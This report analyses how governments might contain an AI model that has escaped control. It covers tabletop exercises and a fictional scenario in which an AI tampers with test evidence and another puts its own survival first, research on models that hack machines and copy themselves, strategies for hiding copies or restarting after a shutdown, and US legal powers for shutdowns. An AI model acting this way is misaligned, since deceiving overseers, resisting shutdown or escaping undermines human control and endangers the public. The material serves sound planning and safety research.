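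The AI Futures Project explores a mix of these policies in a written scenario, *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026). The US government suspects that the leading company's model, Agent-4, is misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals its developers did not intend. The President orders Agent-4 and a rival company's model, Elara-3, to test each other under the supervision of the Department of Energy. In a week they run hundreds of tests that would have taken human researchers months to devise. Readers know that Elara-3 is right about Agent-4, but Agent-4 has tampered with the evidence, and the human scientists find the results ambiguous. The President has Agent-4 shut down and lets Elara-3 keep running under very strict controls.

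This decision is sensible given the evidence available to the fictional President. It shuts down one system, spares another and leaves the rest of the economy alone. However, Chinese hackers have already stolen a copy of Agent-4 without Washington noticing, so the shutdown doesn't stop every copy. It also ends the United States' lead over China. The story is forecasting fiction in which nobody played the President, so it can't show what real officials would choose. It does illustrate well that picking the AI to trust may be as hard as finding the one that escaped.

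### How the AI Futures Project's exercise works

The AI Futures Project also runs a tabletop exercise based on *AI 2027*, in which players can try such policies and see how others respond. About 25 earlier tabletop exercises informed the scenario, which was published in April 2025. According to a resource page from the human-resources association SHRM, the project has run its exercise for more than 200 people, including experts and policymakers.

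In one session described by the AI researcher Steven Adler, a dozen people each played a role. Adler played the AI, two others played the US President and the President's Chief of Staff, and one person represented everyone working on AI safety. Each 30-minute round stood for a few months, during which the AI became more capable, including at training still more powerful AI.

Adler began by rolling dice to determine the values of the AI he was playing. The project's staff, like many AI researchers, believe that nobody yet knows how to make AI systems behave as intended, so the exercise leaves to chance whether the first powerful ones share human values. Adler's roll was a bad one for the humans. His AI was to put its own survival ahead of doing what was right for humanity if the two conflicted, though it wasn't evil.

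A public notice for the *AI 2027 Tabletop Exercise* of the Montréal community for AI safety, ethics, and governance describes some of the rules. The roles include the US government, China, the press and public, the AIs, and the management and safety team of a leading AI company, which are listed separately. A facilitator called "Reality" plays the rest of the world and rules on contested actions, rolling dice when the outcome is uncertain. Each turn covers one to three months, and a session takes three to four hours. The scenario in the 2026 version begins in January 2028, just after a US company has built an AI that can work like a remote employee. An earlier version began in April 2027, when an AI could already program better than any human and China had a copy of it. At least one group in Europe has played at a faster pace, with ten minutes of play representing a month.

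This exercise is very different from RAND's. A player represents the AI and can respond to a shutdown, and China may have a player who can refuse to join it. The players' choices also affect later turns, so a shutdown in one turn can change the next, which was impossible in the Robot Insurgency scenario. However, the AI's capabilities rise at the pace *AI 2027* forecasts. Players may be able to interrupt that rise, but they can't discover during the exercise that the forecast was too fast.

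It is hard for a person to play a superintelligence realistically. Adler thought his plans were probably all worse than what a real one would devise, which makes the exercise too easy for the humans. But players who have been told that their opponent is superhuman may also overestimate it, assuming it can get around any obstacle even when nobody at the table can say how.

### The session that ended with the servers unplugged

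One participant has described a session in Washington, based on *AI 2027*, whose players included many prominent AI thinkers and people with senior government experience. The AI openly turned against human control, which gave the players a very clear warning. They tried a broad shutdown, halting AI internationally and unplugging the servers.

It took them a few months, and by then a very capable model was hiding on a handful of computers in different places. At the end, most of the players agreed that the model would probably outmanoeuvre everyone else and find some way to expand its power, and they concluded that they had lost.

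The participant blames the delay, because the model escaped before the players had locked everything down. The participant also blames the players' decision to switch off every AI that might have been able to compete with the model, as though they had unlimited time to build safer ones.

The two explanations lead to nearly opposite advice. If the delay was decisive, the players should have unplugged the servers sooner, which supports an early broad shutdown. If the loss of competing AI systems was decisive, a faster broad shutdown might not have helped the players, because it would have removed those systems sooner too. The players tried only one combination, a slow shutdown with no exceptions. Separating the causes would require replaying the crisis twice, once with a fast shutdown that took days and once with a slow one that left a trusted rival system running.

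The shutdown also may not have been as slow as it sounds. A turn in this exercise usually stands for one to three months. If the Washington session followed that pattern, an order that players gave in one turn and completed in the next would have taken "a few months" almost automatically, even if they could have unplugged everything in ten days. The facilitator might have allowed for this, and the real diplomacy could well take months, but the figure is weak evidence about how long a shutdown would take.

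The defeat was also a forecast, because the players judged what the hidden model would probably do next and did not play out the later months. Their judgement depended on the model being a superintelligence, which might use tricks no human would think of. If the model had been of roughly human ability and running on a few computers, the same players might have called the shutdown a success and spent the following year looking for the remaining copies.

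All of this comes from one participant's recollection, written about a year after the event in an essay arguing that even a single rogue superintelligence could be fatal to humanity. The participant may have remembered best the parts that fit that argument. The account is still valuable because it should trouble people who hope for a clear warning. The players got one, agreed on what it meant, secured international action, and still thought they had failed.

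### Sessions in which players tried to agree on a pause

Another participant has written about two sessions that ended very differently. Both took place under the Chatham House Rule, which lets people repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it.

In the first, "Plan A", the humans won easily. The US administration was much more worried about AI, and much more competent, than the participant expects a real one to be. It led an international agreement to pause AI for as long as possible. China made a counterproposal, but even economic partners such as Brazil were too afraid of opposing the United States to support it.

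In the second, "Optimal China", the Chinese government was the worried and competent one. It wanted to avoid both a catastrophe and American dominance of AI, but it had far less computing power and influence, and nothing to offer an American government that was ahead in the race and unwilling to compromise. The AIs won easily. Someone familiar with the exercise thought China could have pressed for a deal earlier and more boldly, though the story began only about nine months before superintelligence.

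The comparison suggests that stopping AI worldwide depends heavily on whether the country with the most compute wants to stop. It doesn't show that such a country would want to, because the designers gave "Plan A" a government that wanted a pause. The players then found that a pause worked. The participant's account of that session mentions no escape, so it isn't evidence about unplugging an escaped model. A pause that begins while developers still control their systems avoids the search for hidden copies. That fits the argument for acting early, but such a pause is a much easier task than the one the Washington players faced.

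"Optimal China" also produced something close to a shutdown by force, when non-nuclear missile strikes destroyed data centres and much of the world's compute. Taiwan, which makes most of the chips, became even more important because each month of its production was now a larger share of the compute that remained. For example, if one month's chips equal 3 per cent of the world's compute and the strikes destroy four-fifths of it, the next month's chips equal 15 per cent of what is left. A broad shutdown that destroys machines would therefore also need a plan for new chips. Without one, it would mainly give an advantage to whoever received the next shipments.

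### Where the views part

Supporters of all three views could accept most of what the players reported, but they would still disagree about how fast an escaped model spreads, how much damage an outage does, and whether any remaining AI deserves trust.

How quickly officials must act depends largely on the time between the first reliable sign of an escape and the point at which nobody can find every copy. If that takes hours, only a shutdown that officials have prepared and authorised in advance could work, but if it takes weeks, they have time to trace the copies and isolate particular machines. Neither exercise measures how fast a model would spread. The AI Futures Project's turns are too long to distinguish hours from weeks, and RAND's scenario skips the week in which the agents spread.

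A small calculation can connect speed with the cost of an outage. Let *p* be the chance that a dangerous model really has escaped, *q* the chance that a shutdown would end the danger, *L* the loss that this would prevent, and *C* the cost of the shutdown itself. On expected cost alone, the shutdown is worth ordering when

*p* × *q* × *L* > *C*.

Suppose the shutdown would cost $10 billion and the escape $30 billion, roughly the cost of the least expensive scenario Stix and colleagues examined. If the shutdown is certain to work, officials should order it once they think an escape is more than one-third likely. If it has only an even chance of working, they need to be more than two-thirds sure. If a delay has reduced that chance to one in four, the shutdown isn't worth ordering even when they are certain of an escape, because it would prevent an expected loss of only $7.5 billion.

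Waiting lets investigators learn more, which brings *p* closer to 0 or 1, but the model may spread in the meantime, which lowers *q*. People who want an early broad shutdown think *q* falls quickly. Those who want a targeted one think *C* is enormous for any broad shutdown and that a smaller measure can achieve much the same *q*. If *L* is human extinction, almost any value of *p* seems to justify almost any outage. That helps explain why people who fear extinction are willing to order a shutdown on evidence that others would find far too weak. They also have reason to be careful about *q*, since a failed shutdown still causes an outage but prevents nothing.

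The exercises provide little information about *C*. The Washington participant doesn't mention how the shutdown affected hospitals, food supplies or banks. It's also unclear whether "all the servers" meant only those running AI, which would be far less harmful to shut down, or nearly every server in the world. RAND's players did worry about harm to the public, but they never tried a shutdown, so they didn't have to deal with the consequences.

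Whether to trust the remaining AI is the hardest of the three disagreements to settle, partly because the answer depends on why the model escaped. If one copy misread an instruction or behaved strangely after an unusual task, other copies of the same model could still be good defenders. But if training gave every copy the same hidden goal, the copies used to search for the escaped model would have reason to help it. A model from another company would be safer in that case, though it may have learned from similar data by similar methods and have similar faults.

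Testing might not reveal the difference in time. In "Optimal China", the AI sought power while observing some ethical limits, and the US laboratories' safety tests missed the problem because they checked mainly for flagrant misbehaviour, which that AI would have avoided anyway. The participant thinks developers still lack good tests for power-seeking and persuasion. A government could judge such a system trustworthy and then, during the emergency, give it access to the networks it was supposed to protect.

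Yet a government that trusts no AI needs to be confident that people can finish the job themselves. A compromise would be to choose and test a few systems before a crisis, and keep them on separate computers with narrow permissions. These systems would need enough compute to be useful. In "Optimal China", one company's AIs made up about a fifth of the world's AIs at the start and more than half at one point, and the many smaller systems used by the public had little effect. People discussing the session afterwards thought the smaller systems could have made a difference if there had been a pause. If that is right, even a modest defensive system could become important once the largest ones are shut down, provided officials have decided beforehand which computers will stay on.

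## Whether a shutdown would reach the escaped model

Officials can decide which computers to leave on only if they know which ones the escaped model needs. A language model is stored as a very large file of numbers, called weights, that developers produce by training. Running it requires software that loads the file and powerful enough chips. As long as every running copy is on the developer's own servers, switching off those servers stops the model, even if it has already acted on computers elsewhere.

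This holds even if the model has broken into computers on another continent, as long as it sends its commands from the developer's data centre. Breaking into another company's systems, as agents built on OpenAI's models did at Hugging Face in 2026, doesn't by itself stop the developer from shutting the model down. Stolen passwords and malicious programs might remain on the victims' machines, and someone would have to clean them up, but the model would no longer be using them. The developer may have to switch off several data centres, but it knows where they are.

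A shutdown may not reach a copy of the model running on someone else's machine. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026), a study for the US research group Palisade Research, Air, Volkov and colleagues told AI models to break into other computers and set up working copies of a model there. Each complete copy ran on its new machine and needed nothing more from the old one. Euronews' *AI models can hack computers and self-replicate onto new machines* (2026) reports that shutting down one infected computer would therefore not be enough if working copies already existed elsewhere.

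### What a missed copy costs

The effect of a shutdown depends heavily on how many copies it misses. Suppose 1,000 machines each run one copy of the model, and a shutdown removes 99 per cent of the copies. If the remaining ten double in number every day, there will be 1,000 again after about 6.6 days.

In general, if a shutdown removes a share *r* of the copies and the rest double in number every *D* days, the time until they are back to where they started is

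*T* = *D* × log₂(1 / (1 − *r*)).

| Share removed | Copies left out of 1,000 | Time to return, doubling every 6 hours | Doubling every day | Doubling every week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 100 | 0.8 days | 3.3 days | 23 days |
| 99% | 10 | 1.7 days | 6.6 days | 47 days |
| 99.9% | 1 | 2.5 days | 10 days | 70 days |
| 100% | 0 | Never | Never | Never |

Removing 99 per cent of the copies rather than 90 gives investigators more than three extra weeks to find the rest if the copies double weekly, but less than one extra day if they double every six hours.

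Acting sooner doesn't reduce the number of copies that eventually remain if officials remove the same share either way. Suppose there are 1,000 copies today and the number grows eightfold in three days. If officials remove 99 per cent today, the remaining ten become 80 in three days. If they wait three days, the 1,000 copies become 8,000, and removing 99 per cent of those also leaves 80. Waiting allows three more days of damage, but if officials use that time to find more of the machines and remove 99.9 per cent, only eight copies are left instead of 80.

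Speed matters much more when there are few copies, because responders might then find them all. Suppose they have a 99 per cent chance of finding any given copy, and missing one doesn't make them more likely to miss another. Their chance of finding every copy is about 90 per cent if there are ten, 37 per cent if there are 100, and 1 in 23,000 if there are 1,000. An early shutdown could therefore end the crisis, whereas a later one would mostly give responders more time, and how much depends on how complete the shutdown is.

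Officials could also repeat the shutdown. If each round removes 99 per cent of the copies and the rest double daily, a round every five days leaves about a third as many copies as the round before. But the copies that survive the first round are probably the best hidden, so the second would probably catch a smaller share.

All these figures are based on the assumption that surviving copies keep finding new machines at a steady rate. The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves* reports that Palisade has published a simulator of a worst-case spread, but a simulation can't establish how quickly a real model would find computers able to run it.

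### How far hardware limits an escape

The scarcity of suitable computers is the best reason to doubt the example. A model that needs a rack of specialised chips can't spread like an ordinary computer virus, which runs on almost anything. If only a limited number of data centres could host it, officials could list them in advance and isolate them one by one.

Experts who weren't involved in Palisade's research make this objection in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*. Jeff Watkins, chief AI officer at the consultancy NorthStar Intelligence, says it is "not currently feasible" for something as powerful as Anthropic's Mythos to copy itself this way because it needs so many resources. Sending hundreds of gigabytes across a monitored company network would also probably look suspicious, and the article puts the weights in Palisade's test at about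 119 gigabytes.

The test supports part of this objection, because no frontier model in it copied itself. The closed models, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, had no access to their own weights, so Air and colleagues gave them a smaller model from the Qwen family to copy. Anyone can download that family's weights. Excluding runs in which the model refused the task, Claude Opus 4.6 set up a working copy in 29 of 36 attempts and GPT-5.4 in 12 of 36.

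One smaller model, a version of Qwen that needed only a single A100, a chip made for data centres, copied itself in 16 of 48 attempts, not counting refusals. In a separate run, Air and colleagues started it on a machine in Canada, and it copied itself to the United States, then to Finland and then to India. This took 2 hours and 41 minutes, with no human help after the first instruction. They then ended the experiment, though the last copy could have continued.

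That is about 54 minutes per copy, but listing this number in the table as a doubling time would be a mistake. The researchers had told the model to copy itself and had prepared every target. Each target had a suitable chip, one easy security flaw and no further defences. A model on the real internet would have to find such machines, and most computers don't have a suitable chip. The researchers also tested only whether a model can copy itself when told to, not whether it would try without being told.

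Hardware therefore probably still limits an escape by the largest models, but gives much less protection against smaller ones. A frontier model that is too large to move could also install a smaller model elsewhere, as Claude Opus 4.6 did in most of its attempts. Shutting down the developer's data centre would then stop the more capable model but leave the smaller one running in places officials didn't know about.

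The protection may also weaken as small models improve. An older Qwen model with 35 billion parameters (the individual numbers in its weights) never produced a working copy in 25 attempts, while its successor of the same size did so in 4 of 31, though with samples this small the difference could partly be luck. The change is clearer among Anthropic's models. Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, succeeded in 2 of 36 attempts, and the version released in February 2026 succeeded in 29 of 36. This shows greater skill at breaking in and installing a model, but it doesn't make the largest models any easier to move.

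The files' large size helps defenders only if they are monitoring the network and can respond quickly. At one gigabit per second, a common office speed, 119 gigabytes takes about 16 minutes to send. An automatic alarm could stop the transfer in that time, but someone reading the log the next morning would be too late.

Scarce chips limit where a model can run, but its weights can be stored on ordinary disks until suitable chips become available. In some of Palisade's runs, the AI didn't copy the Qwen weights from the first machine because it found that it could download them from Hugging Face. A shutdown can stop the running copies of a public model like this, but it can't delete every stored copy.

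### Three options with global reach

If a model has already spread worldwide, officials may look for a measure that reaches everywhere at once. Vermeer, a RAND scientist, told Vox that "people throw out these wild options as viable possibilities" in discussions of such crises. His paper examines three of them: an electromagnetic pulse, an internet shutdown, and AI tools built to fight the escaped model. He chose options the United States might be able to carry out alone and at short notice against an AI that threatens catastrophe. He left out more local measures such as cutting power to data centres, so his doubts about the three don't apply to a targeted shutdown.

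#### Electromagnetic pulse

Some of RAND's players suggested electromagnetic pulse weapons. The United States would produce the kind of pulse Vermeer considers by detonating nuclear warheads in space. The pulse creates high voltages in wires and can burn out the electronics attached to them. At its strongest, it would induce about 500 volts in an antenna one centimetre long, which could permanently damage small components.

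Buildings weaken the pulse. Metal walls without windows reduce its strength tenfold, and large data centres may be particularly well shielded. Each warhead would produce a strong field over only about 100,000 square kilometres, so covering the contiguous United States would take roughly 50 to 100 warheads, and a tenth of the world's land would take about 150. The detonations would need pauses of unknown length between them while the atmosphere recovered.

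Vermeer thinks the option could make sense only if four conditions held. The pulse would have to disable enough of the electronics that the AI uses, and the United States would need enough suitable warheads. The damage would have to hurt the AI more than it hurt people's ability to keep fighting it. Other nuclear powers would also have to not retaliate, although the explosions would look like the start of a nuclear war. Nobody can test the first condition without setting off a pulse. The power grid may also be easier to damage than the data centres, so people could lose electricity while some copies of the AI survive.

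#### Internet shutdown

An internet shutdown would aim to stop copies of the model from spreading and coordinating with one another. In the most sweeping method in Vermeer's paper, the companies that run the internet's backbone would withdraw the routes that tell other networks how to reach them. If they all did so at once, nearly the whole internet would become unreachable. But the US government would need control of almost all of these companies at the same time, and many are based abroad. A capable AI might also find other routes through smaller networks.

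The domain name system, the directory that converts website names into numerical addresses, would probably be easier to shut down. Twelve organisations operate its central servers, nine of them based in the United States and the others in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan. But many other computers keep temporary copies of the directory, so it might take a day for most lookups to fail. An AI could also use the numerical addresses directly. Vermeer calls the system "a solution to a human problem", and losing it could hurt people far more than the AI.

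Officials could instead physically disconnect equipment. There are more than 1,000 exchange points where networks meet, and more than 600 undersea cables in use or planned. Vermeer thinks disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchanges and some important groups of cables would probably disrupt most internet traffic. Satellites, private cables and connections within countries would still work, so the disconnection would slow an escaped model without fully isolating its copies.

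In the earlier example, an internet shutdown would lengthen the doubling time but remove no copies. If the doubling time rose from a day to a week, ten copies would take 47 days to reach 1,000 instead of 6.6. The delay could be very valuable, but someone would still have to find the copies without the internet and while essential services were failing. The search might take longer than the public could endure a shutdown.

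#### AI against AI

Vermeer considers two kinds of specialised AI. "Digital vermin" would copy themselves onto as many computers as possible and use up the capacity that the escaped model needs, presumably depriving the machines' owners of it as well. A "hunter/killer" AI would search for copies of the model and delete them.

Both would need to break into computers and adapt to a capable opponent. Vermeer, too, suspects that a hunter kept under human control might be too weak to win. The hunter would have one important advantage: a government could give it whole data centres, while the escaped model would have to steal computing power from scattered machines. He suggests building a kill switch into the vermin so that people could remove them after the crisis, but the escaped model might discover the switch and use it.

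Vermeer thinks these tools are more likely to work than an electromagnetic pulse or an internet shutdown. But nobody has built a hunter program, so a government that learned of an escape today couldn't deploy one.

He suggests using AI tools first, then an internet shutdown, and an electromagnetic pulse only as a last resort. Starting with the tools makes sense because they need working networks to move between infected machines, but he doubts that even the combination would be enough. If governments and companies had planned together beforehand, they could instead use quick local and national measures, including those his paper leaves out. His findings are therefore strong evidence against one country improvising a worldwide shutdown alone, but much weaker evidence against a shutdown that many countries have prepared.

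### Matching the response to the incident

Ross Gruetzemacher of Wichita State University, one of Vermeer's reviewers, has since proposed a way to decide which measures an incident justifies. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) uses the 2026 International AI Safety Report's definition of loss of control, which requires that regaining control be either extremely costly or impossible. It treats the two cases separately because a response plan can help only if control can still be regained.

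He then divides the extremely costly cases by cause. In an accidental loss of control, no system is trying to defeat its operators. For example, many AI systems might react to one another too quickly for people to intervene. Automatic "circuit-breakers", like the rules that halt stock trading when prices fall too fast, suit these incidents because disconnecting the systems stops the process. In an adversarial case, an AI deliberately works against human control and adapts to each countermeasure. Officials then need measures they can step up gradually, and should keep each in place until they have verified that the threat is gone.

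For both kinds of incident, Gruetzemacher sets out three classes of response.

| Class | Scale of the response | Accidental: circuit-breakers | Adversarial: escalating measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Local, up to a single data centre | Automatic kill switches, isolated environments, points where a person must approve the next step | Closer monitoring, isolation of particular systems, defensive AI |
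| 1 | Serious restrictions on infrastructure | Emergency shutdowns by regulators, division of national networks, emergency controls on compute | Division or shutdown of networks, denial of compute, a coordinated international response |
| 2 | Widespread emergency shutdown of critical infrastructure | Simultaneous shutdowns in several countries, separation of infrastructure across borders | Shutdown of power and production, despite catastrophic harm, to prevent an even worse outcome |

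The step from Class 0 to Class 1 may be abrupt. Gruetzemacher thinks that once an incident spreads beyond one data centre, it probably involves many copies or many interacting systems, so officials would likely need to shut down more than two or three sites.

He proposes that officials use a class of measures once the incident has caused about as much damage as those measures would. This sensibly guards against overreaction, but it leaves out the chance that the measures fail.

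Waiting for the damage to build up could also mean missing the best chance to stop the model. Gruetzemacher describes a brief "self-exfiltration window", in which a very capable AI has just escaped but still depends on computers that people can identify. There are only a few copies at that point, which favours acting fast, and fairly small measures might be enough. He contrasts this with a "swarm" of less capable agents spread across cloud services and personal devices, which are hard to remove because there are so many of them. The small models in Palisade's test look more like the beginning of a swarm than like a single powerful AI escaping.

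Stopping the spread is only the first half of Gruetzemacher's response. An AI may survive in a few places, unable to do much, and start again when governments restore the networks. It might have hidden its weights in pieces on people's devices, with a program set to restart it once the news reported that restrictions were ending. He admits that a model running this way would be very slow. Still, if officials lift the restrictions before removing the threat, the AI could spread again.

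He would therefore use Vermeer's hunters mainly after containment, to find what remains. This avoids relying on an untested tool in the first hours, but if officials have disconnected the networks, the hunters can't travel between the machines they are meant to clean. He doesn't resolve this problem. Officials might have to reconnect a few machines at a time under close watch, or carry the hunters to each site. The surest alternative is to replace the computers and network equipment, which he thinks governments would consider only after damage on a nearly existential scale.

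For cases where control would be impossible to recover, Gruetzemacher proposes resilience, which means identifying the conditions that would prevent recovery and removing them one by one before any escape. Robots, for instance, could require regular authorisation from equipment under human control, enforced in hardware so that software couldn't override it. Large power plants could keep physical shutdown controls that no cyberattack can bypass. Both measures rely on physical and mathematical limits that would also apply to a superintelligence, so people wouldn't have to outthink it during a crisis.

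Gruetzemacher also wants governments to prepare for the harm a shutdown would do, by securing supplies of food, medicine and power. A president who expects people to starve may refuse to order a shutdown even when it would work. Preparation would reduce the deaths and make the order easier to give. He suggests that it might also deter an AI from attempting a takeover, because the threat of a shutdown would be more believable. This is his most speculative claim, because it assumes an AI that weighs its chances and prefers to wait.

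The framework leaves out detection and verification, which Gruetzemacher acknowledges is a serious gap. Officials must know whether an incident is accidental or adversarial to choose a column of the table, but RAND's players began without knowing whether an AI was responsible. A circuit-breaker designed to reset quickly could be the wrong choice if an adversarial AI is waiting for the reset. He also says little about how countries would coordinate, which would be essential if copies of the model had spread across borders.

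Gruetzemacher argues that resilience is politically easier than slowing AI development. But a complete list of the conditions that make recovery impossible would need many experts and constant revision, and he says it is unclear which organisation could manage the work.

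## Legal powers to order a shutdown or seize compute

RAND's players wanted the government to isolate data centres, disconnect vulnerable infrastructure and stop dangerous machines. Smith and colleagues don't name a statute that would have allowed the government to do any of this, so anyone who uses their report for planning has to identify the legal authority themselves.

Tom's Hardware's *Top AI labs reportedly planning for catastrophic AI event fallout*, which relays reporting by Axios, describes Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers privately rehearsing scenarios in which a rogue AI disrupts banks, telecommunications or electricity, but it mentions no legal powers. One of the planners' concerns is how to educate Congress after a major incident, because they expect lawmakers to try to slow or stop AI development.

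Legal powers are easier to compare when applied to one example. Suppose the President's advisers believe that copies of an escaped model are running in a Virginia data centre, and they want the whole site shut down tonight. A US cloud company owns the building but didn't develop the model, and hospitals and banks also rent machines there.

The quickest way to get the machines shut down is to telephone the company that owns them and ask. It can generally switch them off without anyone's permission. But it may doubt the evidence, and customers using unaffected machines could sue it for breaking their contracts. Even a willing company might therefore want a formal order to show a court later. The table lists the main powers that could support such an order.

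| Power | Trigger | What it permits | Whom it binds | Where it stops tonight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Communications Act, section 706 | For wired networks, war or a threat of war | Closing or taking control of communications facilities | Owners of those facilities in the US | No hostile state may be involved, and a data centre may not qualify |
| International Emergency Economic Powers Act | An emergency arising largely from a foreign threat | Blocking or regulating dealings in property with a foreign interest | Anyone under US jurisdiction | The model and most customers may be American |
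| Defense Production Act | A national defence need, usually a shortage | Putting government orders first and directing how facilities are used | US businesses | Congress designed it to obtain supplies |
| Emergency cyber directive | A substantial threat to a federal agency's information security | Any lawful action on the agency's systems | Civilian federal agencies | Private customers stay online |
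| Court warrant | Probable cause connected with a crime | Searching, copying and seizing specified data or equipment | Whoever holds what the warrant describes | It suits particular machines better than a whole site |

### Powers that depend on the culprit

Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934 comes closest to an internet kill switch in existing law. The President can close radio stations after proclaiming a war, a disaster or another national emergency, but can close wired communication facilities only after proclaiming a war or threat of war involving the United States. Data centres connect to the internet mostly by cable, so the stricter condition would probably apply.

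In the first turn of RAND's scenario, a president could perhaps meet the legal requirement for ordering a shutdown, because China is a suspect and players regarded a Chinese attack as an act of war. By the second turn, everyone knows that no government commands the agents, so the legal basis for a shutdown is much weaker even though the case for one is strongest.

It is also unclear whether a data centre is a facility for wire communication. The Act's definition includes equipment and services incidental to sending signals by cable, which fits the site's routers and fibre links much better than the racks of chips running a model. The President might therefore have a better claim to cut the site's connections than to turn off its computers. That could be enough, since RAND's players meant to isolate a data centre, but the model would keep running inside. No president has used section 706 to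 close part of the internet, so the company's lawyers would have little precedent to rely on.

Under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA), the President must first declare a national emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" whose source lies wholly or substantially outside the United States. The President can then block or regulate many kinds of transactions, including the use of property in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest. American governments have used the Act mainly for sanctions.

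A Chinese or terrorist attack would easily meet the foreign-source requirement, but a model that escaped from a San Francisco laboratory might not. Government lawyers could argue that the threat had become substantially foreign once copies were attacking from servers abroad, but they would need evidence of where the copies were. They would also need to show a foreign interest in the property. Foreign customers' accounts in the Virginia data centre would probably qualify, but a local hospital's would not. An order covering only the foreign accounts would leave much of the site running.

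An executive order issued under IEEPA in January 2021 directed the Commerce Department to write rules requiring cloud companies to verify their foreign customers. The Act allows outright confiscation only during armed hostilities or after an attack by a foreign country or foreign nationals. The Supreme Court has also read the Act's general words narrowly, holding in *Learning Resources v. Trump* (2026) that the power to regulate imports did not include a power to impose tariffs.

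RAND's players listed isolating suspect data centres among their "no-regret" measures. This may well be the right step whoever the culprit is, but the President's authority to order it under these two Acts depends on who it is. Faster attribution would therefore help settle whether the President has that authority, as well as helping with diplomacy.

### Borrowing a power made for shortages

Under the Defense Production Act of 1950, the President can make companies put government orders ahead of all others when national defence requires it, and can allocate materials, services and facilities. The Act doesn't require a foreign enemy. Its definition of national defence includes protecting and restoring critical infrastructure, so responding to an escaped model's attack on water plants would probably qualify.

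The simplest way to use the Act would be for the government to order computing time at the Virginia site and demand priority over other customers. Officials could then displace those customers and leave the machines idle. But the escaped model isn't a paying customer, and if it had broken into machines rented by a hospital, the order could remove it only by taking those machines away from the hospital.

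An allocation order could work more directly. The Commerce Department's rules describe directives that can divert selected facilities from one purpose to another or prohibit their use, which would seem to cover switching off a data centre. However, the rules reserve allocation orders for cases where supplies are too short, or where priority orders would seriously disrupt the economy. The government would have to explain what was in short supply. It could say that it needed clean computing capacity to defend the country, but that would justify taking over the site much better than shutting it down.

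The Act protects businesses from liability for damage that results from complying with an order, a protection that a nervous company would value. The criminal penalty for wilful disobedience is a fine of up to $10,000 or a year in prison, and a fine that size would matter little to a large cloud company.

Most of these powers expire unless Congress renews them. The 2018 renewal ran to 30 September 2025, so before drafting anything, a government lawyer would have to check that a later extension was in force that night.

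According to press reports from February 2026, the Pentagon threatened to use the Act against Anthropic in a dispute over the company's limits on military use of its models. The Pentagon wanted more access to an AI system, whereas a shutdown order would cut off access. The episode is still relevant to both sides of the argument over new powers, because officials are evidently willing to stretch an old law to cover AI and may do so for reasons that have little to do with safety.

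### Directives and warrants

Emergency cyber directives are faster and have a clearer purpose. The Secretary of Homeland Security can issue one when a civilian agency's information security faces a substantial threat, and the agency must then take whatever lawful action the directive specifies. In December 2020, after attackers compromised software made by SolarWinds, such a directive required agencies to disconnect or power down the affected products.

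A directive could make federal agencies move their work out of the Virginia data centre. It could also cover systems that a contractor runs for an agency. But the law gives Homeland Security no similar control over the hospitals, the banks or the cloud company itself. If the escaped model were on one of their machines, the directive would protect the government's data but leave the model running.

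A court warrant can authorize the government to act on private computers. In 2021 the FBI obtained one to remove malicious programs from hundreds of American computers running Microsoft's Exchange email software. Attackers had installed the programs to keep their access, and many owners hadn't managed to remove them. The FBI copied the programs as evidence and then deleted them remotely, in most cases without the owners knowing beforehand. It didn't repair the weakness the attackers had used or look for other malicious programs.

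Federal rules usually limit a judge to searches within the local district. Since 2016, a judge has also been able to authorise remote searches of computers elsewhere if someone has hidden the computers' location, or if a hacking investigation involves damaged computers in five or more districts. Judges can approve warrants by telephone, so delay need not be the main obstacle. The Virginia site's location is known, so an ordinary warrant from a local judge would be enough.

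This is the best legal fit for a targeted shutdown. Agents could delete the model's weights and stop its programs on the infected machines while the hospital's other systems stayed on. But they would have to tell the judge what they were looking for and where, and show probable cause to believe it was connected with a crime. Suspicion that a model might be somewhere in a building full of servers would do little to meet these requirements.

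Escaped models raise a further problem because hacking laws punish people, and a model isn't legally a person. If a thief had released the model, the thief's crime could support a warrant. If the model escaped by itself after an ordinary instruction, prosecutors might struggle to say who had committed an offence. A judge might still accept that investigators need to search the machines before they can rule out a human culprit. That argument would be stronger on the first day than after officials had announced that nobody was controlling the model.

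### The order Anthropic received in June 2026

The government has already caused something close to a shutdown of two frontier models by using a power that isn't in the table. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic, in a letter received on 12 June 2026, to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 by any foreign national, including those inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Rozenshtein thinks the legal authority, which comes from export control law, is plausible, but that the facts remain unclear.

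On its face, the order restricted only foreigners' use of the models. But it indirectly caused a de facto global shutdown because Anthropic couldn't verify its users' nationality at scale, according to Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026), which summarises Rozenshtein's article.

The same approach would do little about the escaped model in the Virginia data centre. Export controls govern who may receive a technology, and the model would not need anyone to grant it access. The cloud company could remove every foreign customer and still have the model on its machines. Commerce's letter was effective because Anthropic controlled access to the models and complied. A similar letter would be just as useful against an escaped model that still ran only on its developer's servers. Officials would have the least need for creative uses of the law in that case, because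 the developer would probably want to stop the model too.

### Taking over the machines

Some of RAND's players wanted AI research to continue through a crisis, and defenders would need chips to do that research. A government might therefore want to run its own systems in the Virginia data centre. Doing so would be a compute seizure, in which a government takes physical or legal control of privately owned compute.

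The main precedent is *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952). During the Korean War, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to take over most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. Truman argued that the army needed steel and that he could act under his general constitutional powers. The Supreme Court ruled six to three that neither the Constitution nor any statute allowed the seizure.

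Truman's lawyers told the Court that the Defense Production Act's procedure for seizing property was too cumbersome and slow for the crisis. The government could make a similar argument in an AI emergency. The Court did not accept that this inconvenience gave the president the power to seize property. Congress later let the Act's seizure provisions lapse, so a president today would have even less legal authority to rely on.

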